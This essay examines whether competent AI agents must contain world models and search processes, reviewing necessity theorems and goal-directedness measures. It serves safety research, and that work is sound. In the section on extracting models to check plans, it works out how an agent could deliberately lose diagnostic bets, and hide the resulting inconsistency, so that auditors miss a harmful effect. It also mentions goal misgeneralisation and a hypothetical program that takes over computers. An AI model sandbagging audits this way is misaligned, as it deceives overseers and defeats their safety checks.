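The *agent structure problem* asks whether a system that behaves like an agent must be built like one. Scott Garrabrant wrote a short post on the idea in 2019, according to the Dovetail fellowship's page on the problem. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), John Wentworth asks for a proof that a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process.

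Wentworth uses "search process" to mean a component that accepts any goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan. It need not list every possible action. It counts as a component because the rest of the system interacts with it only by supplying goals and receiving plans.

A proof doesn't count if it shows only that a system behaves as if it had these parts, or if it assumes a fully observed environment. Theorem 1 does both. Its extension to hidden states drops the assumption of full observation but still describes only the policy.

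In the comments on Wentworth's post, Alex Flint proposed possible counterexamples, including a program that waits 24 hours and then takes over computers through a security flaw. The program affects distant machines without any model or planning, but another commenter replied that it isn't robust because it stops working once someone fixes the flaw.

Flint's other example is harder to dismiss. An agent starts with a rough plan and repeatedly samples some possible models of the world. It scores each model against its evidence, then adjusts the plan slightly to suit the better-scoring ones. Flint argues that the plan should converge to the one an agent with separate modelling and planning would choose, although the sampling agent never stores an overall picture of the world. Sampling generally needs more computation, so Flint suggests trying to prove that the most efficient version must keep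 modelling and planning apart.

Dovetail has outlined what a theorem would need. It needs a class of environments varied enough to defeat tricks such as following the left-hand wall. It also needs a class of policies with definite description lengths, a measure of performance, and a measure of agent structure from 0 to 1. The theorem would say that

$$\text{structure}(\pi) \ge 1 - \epsilon(t, d, L)$$

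for every policy $\pi$ with a description of at most $L$ bits whose performance after $t$ steps is within $d$ of the ideal. The limit on length is there to exclude lookup tables. The hope is that $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero as the agent runs for longer and performs better. But the outline doesn't define the measure of structure, so there is no precise conjecture to prove yet.

### What robust automata have in common

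A later result from the same fellowship is much more modest. It assumes that the policy is a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The machine reads the history and the goal as a string of symbols, and its action depends only on the state it ends in.

The environments get larger without limit, and each has a finite number of goals. The policy's score in an environment is the sum of its chances of success over every combination of goal and starting state.

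A finite lookup table that takes a default action for unlisted inputs can list only finitely many combinations of goal and starting state. For every other combination, it takes the default action at every step. Its score can therefore exceed that of a policy that always takes the default action by at most a fixed amount, no matter how large the environment gets.

If an automaton's lead over every single-action policy grows without limit, it can't be equivalent to a lookup table, in which every long enough input ends in the same default state. The automaton must choose each of at least two actions on infinitely many inputs. Because it has finitely many states, it can do this only by returning to earlier states as it reads, so its diagram must contain a loop for each of these actions.

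The two loops can coincide. A machine that switches between "left" and "right" with each symbol it reads has one loop, which passes through both states.

The proof derives internal structure from performance, but the structure is very simple. Suppose a robot works in longer and longer corridors, and each instruction says whether the target is to the left or the right. A robot that only remembers that word succeeds every time, while one that always goes left succeeds about half the time. The robot that remembers the word has the required loops, but no map, values or search procedure. The proof's condition also concerns growth without limit, so no finite set of tests can establish that a real system meets it.

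### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, try to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal by testing how well that goal predicts its behaviour. For each level of success at the goal, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it. They then choose the level whose behaviour best predicts what the system does, and measure how much this improves on guessing every action with equal probability.

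Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes towards a piece of cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives an average log probability of $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 = -0.50$, compared with $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$ for guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. The score also depends on the list of candidate goals. If the list includes rewards for doing whatever the system already does, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's second explanation, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in small artificial environments, not on language models. The measure is evidence only about whether behaviour can be described as goal-seeking.

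Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal in its prompt:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{score with full use of its abilities} - \text{random score}}.$$

For example, a model might have to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. If random choices would give 15 cm, careful measurement would give 17.4 cm, and the model achieves 16.8 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.75. Testing the model separately on each part of the task gives an estimate of what it would achieve by fully using its abilities.

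Most of the models tested in early 2025 scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model measured the blocks fewer times when it had to build something than when measuring was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The ranking of the models was similar across tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something stable about each model.

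A perfectly obedient system would score 1, so the score measures diligence more than having goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that it covers only the goal in the prompt, and that a low score might reflect a competing goal from training, such as keeping answers short.

The more recent paper *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* trained probes on the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it moved through grids towards a marked square. The probes could place the goal within two squares on average, even in the largest grids, using the model's activity from before it began to reason. About 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the map the probes recovered. Some of these matches could be chance, because misplacing the agent or the goal changes which moves are best.

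The probes also predicted the model's next move 66 per cent of the time after it had reasoned, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Before it had reasoned, they predicted its next five moves 7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. This is weak evidence of a search procedure, since a robot that follows stored numbers through a maze also has predictable moves.

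The evidence that the representation drives action is incomplete. Altering the model's activity in one layer, at the positions where the probes had worked, didn't change its moves. Altering every layer at once changed them, but only at the symbols describing the grid or just before the answer. Doing so at the grid symbols is close to showing the model a different grid.

The same study added a key that served no purpose. When the grid offered two equally short routes, one of them through the key, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. In another grid, 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a standing goal, but the behaviour could equally be a habit.

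Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, question both behavioural and internal tests of goal-directedness. One internal method trains a classifier to distinguish networks trained with sparse feedback from those trained with dense feedback, and counts the sparse-feedback networks as goal-directed. Such a classifier might detect only how a network was trained.

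### What a useful theorem would need

A more useful theorem would assume that an agent with limited memory and computation stays competent when we change its goals or environment. It would conclude that the agent contains a component with a specified function, such as storing a destination, so that altering the stored destination redirects the agent. Parts of this theorem exist, but nobody has combined them.

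| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Nayebi's theorems for average failure rates | Evidence that real agents meet the conditions |
| Resource limit | Wentworth's theorem about minimal summaries, and the result for finite automata | A limit on computation that forces modelling and planning apart |
| Changed goals | Theorem 1 | Any conclusion about standing goals |
| Changed environments | Richens and Everitt's causal theorem | A version for agents whose utility we don't know |
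| Specified component | Wentworth's informal description of a search process | A measurable definition, and a proof that competent agents must have one |

We can already prove a small part of this for goals that we assign. Suppose a robot is told once which of 64 rooms is its base, and must later return there from anywhere in the building. When it enters room 12, it should stop if its base is room 12 and keep going if its base is room 40. The same holds for every other pair of rooms. A robot that never makes a mistake must therefore be in a different memory state for each possible base, which takes at least six bits. This proves that the robot stores information about its goal, but not that it searches for a route or would want to return to any room if we hadn't told it to.

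To find a standing goal, we would have to look for outcomes that an agent keeps favouring as we change its assigned goals. The failure rate can't reveal this, because the robot that collects batteries between pushes doesn't fail any more often. We would need to give the agent tasks with several equally good solutions, like the two routes past the key, and record which one it chooses. If its choices kept leading to more batteries, even when we moved the batteries or changed how to collect them, habit would become a less likely explanation. No existing theorem establishes how many such changes would be enough.

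## Alignment arguments that cite the theorems

People have used necessity theorems, or the hope of proving stronger ones, to draw conclusions about how to make AI safe, how capable it can become, and whether it will have something like emotions. The table lists the main conclusions and what still has to be shown to support each.

| Conclusion | Result behind it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| We can extract a capable agent's world model and use it to check the agent's plans | Theorem 1 | Sincere bets, and a list of states that includes the dangerous ones |
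| No general agent can do without a world model | Theorem 1 | Tasks that defeat retries and simple rules |
| A network's activity must contain a world model | Theorem 1 | A step from many separate choices to one internal component |
| Agent-like structure makes dangerous behaviour generalise | None yet | A proof that competence requires the structure, and evidence about the goal |
| Capable agents need something like emotions | Nayebi's Corollary 4 | A reason to expect one variable that affects many tasks |

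### Extracting a model to check an agent's plans

Many safety proposals need a model that predicts the effects of an agent's plans. Richens and colleagues worry that agents trained without an explicit model will become capable in environments we can't model ourselves. They suggest extracting the model from the agent, since the recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks. In the paper, they leave scalable methods to future work. On their conference poster, *General agents need world models*, they promise a "guarantee" that we can extract an accurate model from any sufficiently capable agent and use it to verify the agent's plans.

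The theorem assumes that the agent already succeeds nearly as often as any agent could. We therefore need the recovered model to predict the side effects of the agent's plan, not to check whether the plan is effective.

Mapping a whole environment can take far too many questions, as with the $10^{15}$ bets for the building with 20 lamps, but checking one plan takes fewer. Suppose a plan has 50 steps, each with one intended result. With 500 tries per bet, we can find each switch point in about nine questions, so 450 questions cover the intended results. We can also group all the results we consider harmful and ask about them as one result at each step. Detecting a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm at each step takes 750 or so tries per bet, which adds another 500 questions. But if step 12 goes wrong, the agent will have to act from a state that we haven't asked about.

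The answers are useful only if the agent tries to win every bet. Suppose an agent wants to hide one harmful effect of an action. In the 20-state environment, only 50 of the 100,000 counting bets concern any given transition, so the agent can deliberately lose all 50 and raise its average failure rate by at most 0.0005. The recovered probabilities for that action would no longer add up to one, which might expose the lie. But the agent could prevent this by also losing some of the 50 bets about a harmless outcome, so that we overestimate that outcome's probability. We could catch the agent if we knew the true probabilities, but we wanted its model because we didn't know them, and we can't safely try a dangerous action to find out.

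Richens and colleagues call their algorithm unsupervised because its only input is the policy. But every diagnostic goal refers to particular states, so someone has to list the states first. The lay summary of *General agents need world models* suggests using extracted models to debug agents in environments that we don't fully understand. This could work if we know which states exist but not how likely they are. For example, we might know all of a machine's settings and warning lights, but not how often each setting turns on each light.

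A missing state variable is a bigger problem. Suppose the sticky door opens on 50 per cent of pushes in dry weather and 10 per cent in damp weather, but our list of states leaves out the weather. If the robot can sense damp, it bets according to the day's weather, so we recover 0.5 on dry days and 0.1 on damp ones. We could at least tell from the disagreement that something was missing. If we asked only on dry days, we would trust a model that is wrong on damp days.

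An accurate world model isn't enough for safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, points out that errors can also enter through an agent's observations, its memory, its evaluation of plans, or later updates. In a 2026 post, a researcher at the University of York asks whether world models can represent the assumptions, uncertainties and operating limits that safety claims depend on.

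Lu and colleagues propose a more limited use, which they call a *scoped audit*, covering only transitions that auditors can check in a trusted test environment. For example, an agent's success on a website may depend on a single step such as logging in, so an auditor could start there. They add that certified steps help to compose longer plans safely if the agent actually plans with its internal model. Their maze agent did, because they programmed it to search for the shortest route through an explicit model.

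### Safety proposals that supply their own model

Richens and colleagues cite two safety proposals that need a world model. Both are older than the theorem, and neither depends on it.

*Guaranteed safe AI* (2024) combines a mathematical world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. The world model is a separate component, so the approach doesn't require the agent to contain one.

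In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose *Scientist AI*, a system that would have no goals of its own and would answer questions with probabilities. It would learn causal theories from observations, giving more weight to theories that are short and fit the data. Bengio and colleagues want answers unaffected by an AI's own intentions, which would avoid the problem of insincere bets. Their short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing frontier model to generate hypotheses, rather than to infer probabilities from its choices.

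Scientist AI would also track uncertainty, which counting bets can hide. Suppose an agent believes there is a 70 per cent chance that opening a valve never causes a leak, and a 30 per cent chance that it always does. For any number $r$, the agent will bet on "at most $r$ leaks in ten tries", because it gives that outcome at least a 70 per cent chance. From these bets, we recover a leak probability of zero. If the valve is in fact safe, all the bets are correct, so the agent meets the theorem's conditions. With the same beliefs, Scientist AI would report a 30 per cent chance of a leak, and a safety filter could block the action. Nayebi's threshold bets would also reveal the 30 per cent.

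### Is there a model-free path to general agents?

On the poster, Richens and colleagues also conclude that there is "no model-free path to AGI". Popular accounts go further. In the post *No World Model, No General AI*, Suwandi (2025) calls the result "a fundamental law governing all general agents" and treats it as support for OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's claim that networks trained to predict the next word learn world models. Suwandi reports the theorem's assumptions accurately but doesn't show that language models meet them.

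In reinforcement learning, *model-free* training adjusts a policy directly, without learning an explicit model of the environment. The theorem allows this kind of training, but it implies that if the resulting agent is sufficiently general, its policy encodes a model anyway. Richens and colleagues' safety proposal relies on extracting models from agents trained this way. They argue that the theorem removes a key motivation for model-free methods, because developers can't avoid the work of learning a model. To show that explicit models are the better choice, they would also need evidence that learning a model explicitly is no harder than letting one form implicitly.

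They also argue that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. This is true of the data required, because the recovery algorithm can extract the model from the agent without any more data from the environment. For example, estimating a door's opening rate to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 380 pushes if the true rate is near one half. No training method could reliably produce an agent whose bets are that accurate from far fewer pushes, unless it had other information, such as records of similar doors. The argument is weaker for computation, because the recovery algorithm may need to ask the agent an enormous number of questions.

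The lay summary puts the conclusion more broadly, as "no capability without understanding", and compares an agent to a chess player who needs a mental model of the board, the moves and the opponent. But some games can be won without any model of the opponent. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three sticks from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last stick wins. A robot that moves first can win every game, whatever the opponent's habits, by taking one stick and then always leaving a multiple of four. If we treat the opponent as part of the environment, those habits are part of the transition function, and the robot needs to know them only if we ask it to bet on the opponent's next move.

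For a narrow agent, the theorem guarantees only the knowledge that its tasks test. Bengio and colleagues suggest that narrow systems could be safer if they lack expertise in areas such as persuasion and hacking. Necessity theorems can't show that a system lacks this expertise, because they give a minimum for what an agent's policy encodes, not a maximum. Lacking knowledge also wouldn't always prevent harm, since an agent that can't predict which password will work may still get in if it can keep guessing.

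Richens and colleagues point out that an agent that has to learn while doing its task can learn only as fast as it can interact with its environment. How much this matters depends on the task. At one push per second, 380 pushes take about six minutes, but a farming agent that learns from one harvest a year would need 380 years to see as many harvests.

### What the theorem offers interpretability researchers

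Richens and colleagues point out that a network's policy is a function of its *activations*, the internal activity that leads to its choices. The activations therefore also encode whatever the policy encodes.

But this applies to the activations from many questions taken together. To place one bet on the sticky door, a network only has to choose a side, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the door's opening rate appears anywhere in the activations for that bet. A researcher who trains a probe on those activations might find only the choice.

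Harwood and colleagues conjecture that any information in an agent's actions is also present in whatever produces those actions, but they say they are a long way from showing that this information has the structure of a world model.

The recovery algorithm can still help a researcher who is looking for a model. It gives specific numbers to compare with a probe's output, and it works even when the network's weights are private. If the researcher can recover an opening rate from the bets but not with a probe, they know that the network encodes the rate in some other form. The algorithm also needs no training, unlike a probe, whose training can make it unclear whether the model is in the network, the probe, or the combination of the two. But if the agent plans badly, a probe may find knowledge that the algorithm misses.

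*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* also argues for interpretability, but without using a necessity theorem. It argues that an AI's world model is the easiest interpretability target that would be sufficient for robust alignment. It relies on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that the world itself favours certain concepts, so different AI systems will converge on them and people will understand them.

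Nayebi's Corollary 5 is a limited result of this kind. It shows that if two agents' failure rates on the same tests approach zero, and their memories keep only the distinctions the tests require, then their memory states must match one to one. For example, if two robots each have to remember which of four alarms sounded, each has four memory states, and we can translate between them. But the result doesn't guarantee that people could understand either robot's memory. It also doesn't apply if one robot remembers the time of day as well, and large networks store a great deal that any particular set of tests doesn't require.

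### Danger from structure

*Behavior versus structure*, a page from the Dovetail fellowship, argues that observed behaviour may not generalise. It compares AI systems to sorting programs, which can produce identical outputs by different methods. A system that acts like an agent in tests might not do so elsewhere. According to the page, agent-like structure is dangerous because a system that has it will also act like an agent outside the tests.

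Nobody has proved that competent systems must have this structure. Richens and colleagues proved a different part of the argument, that an agent that is good at the diagnostic bets encodes enough information, in principle, to plan for any goal in the same environment. To conclude that it would succeed at those goals, we would have to add something like the search procedure that Dovetail hopes to prove necessary.

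Even with a search procedure, an agent's competence generalises only as far as its model is accurate. A robot that plans routes on a map of the ground floor can reach any room there, but it can't use that map to plan routes upstairs.

We would also need to know what the agent is searching for. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin at the end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. It was still skilled in the new situation, but it wasn't pursuing the intended goal. Agent-like structure could therefore make an agent effective in new situations, but we couldn't tell from that structure whether the agent would be dangerous.

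A system can also do harm without such structure, like Flint's program that takes over computers without any planning.

### Claims about minds

Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could explain how animals developed abilities such as imagination and social cognition without special causes such as complex social lives. On this account, animals needed a world model because they got no second attempt, and that model could also have supported these other abilities. The explanation requires animals to use the encoded information for those purposes, which the theorem doesn't show. Imagining what would have happened after a different choice also takes more information than transition probabilities contain.

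Nayebi's claim about emotion comes from Corollary 4, which concerns tasks that mix several *regimes*, or background conditions. Suppose a robot is standing by a lift that usually comes when called but usually doesn't during an evacuation. The lift looks the same in both cases, so a robot that bets well on whether the lift will come has to remember whether it heard an alarm.

Nayebi suggests that variables that track regimes resemble emotions, because they persist and can influence behaviour across many tasks. But the corollary requires only that the robot's memory differ between regimes where the correct bet changes. The robot could keep one note about the lift and another about the doors, with no shared variable that affects both. A language model with the alarm message still in its context window also meets the requirement, since the text itself differs between regimes. Similarly, Nayebi's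 result on *informational modularity* shows that memory must keep the distinctions that each block of tests requires, but not that it must keep them in separate components.

Nayebi says the comparison with emotion concerns functional organisation and doesn't commit the paper to any theory of emotion or felt experience. Nayebi also makes no claim about consciousness, because theories of it need more evidence, but adds that experience might depend on how an agent's components combine, though similar behaviour across different brains makes this less likely. The theorems don't support that last remark, because none of them is about experience.
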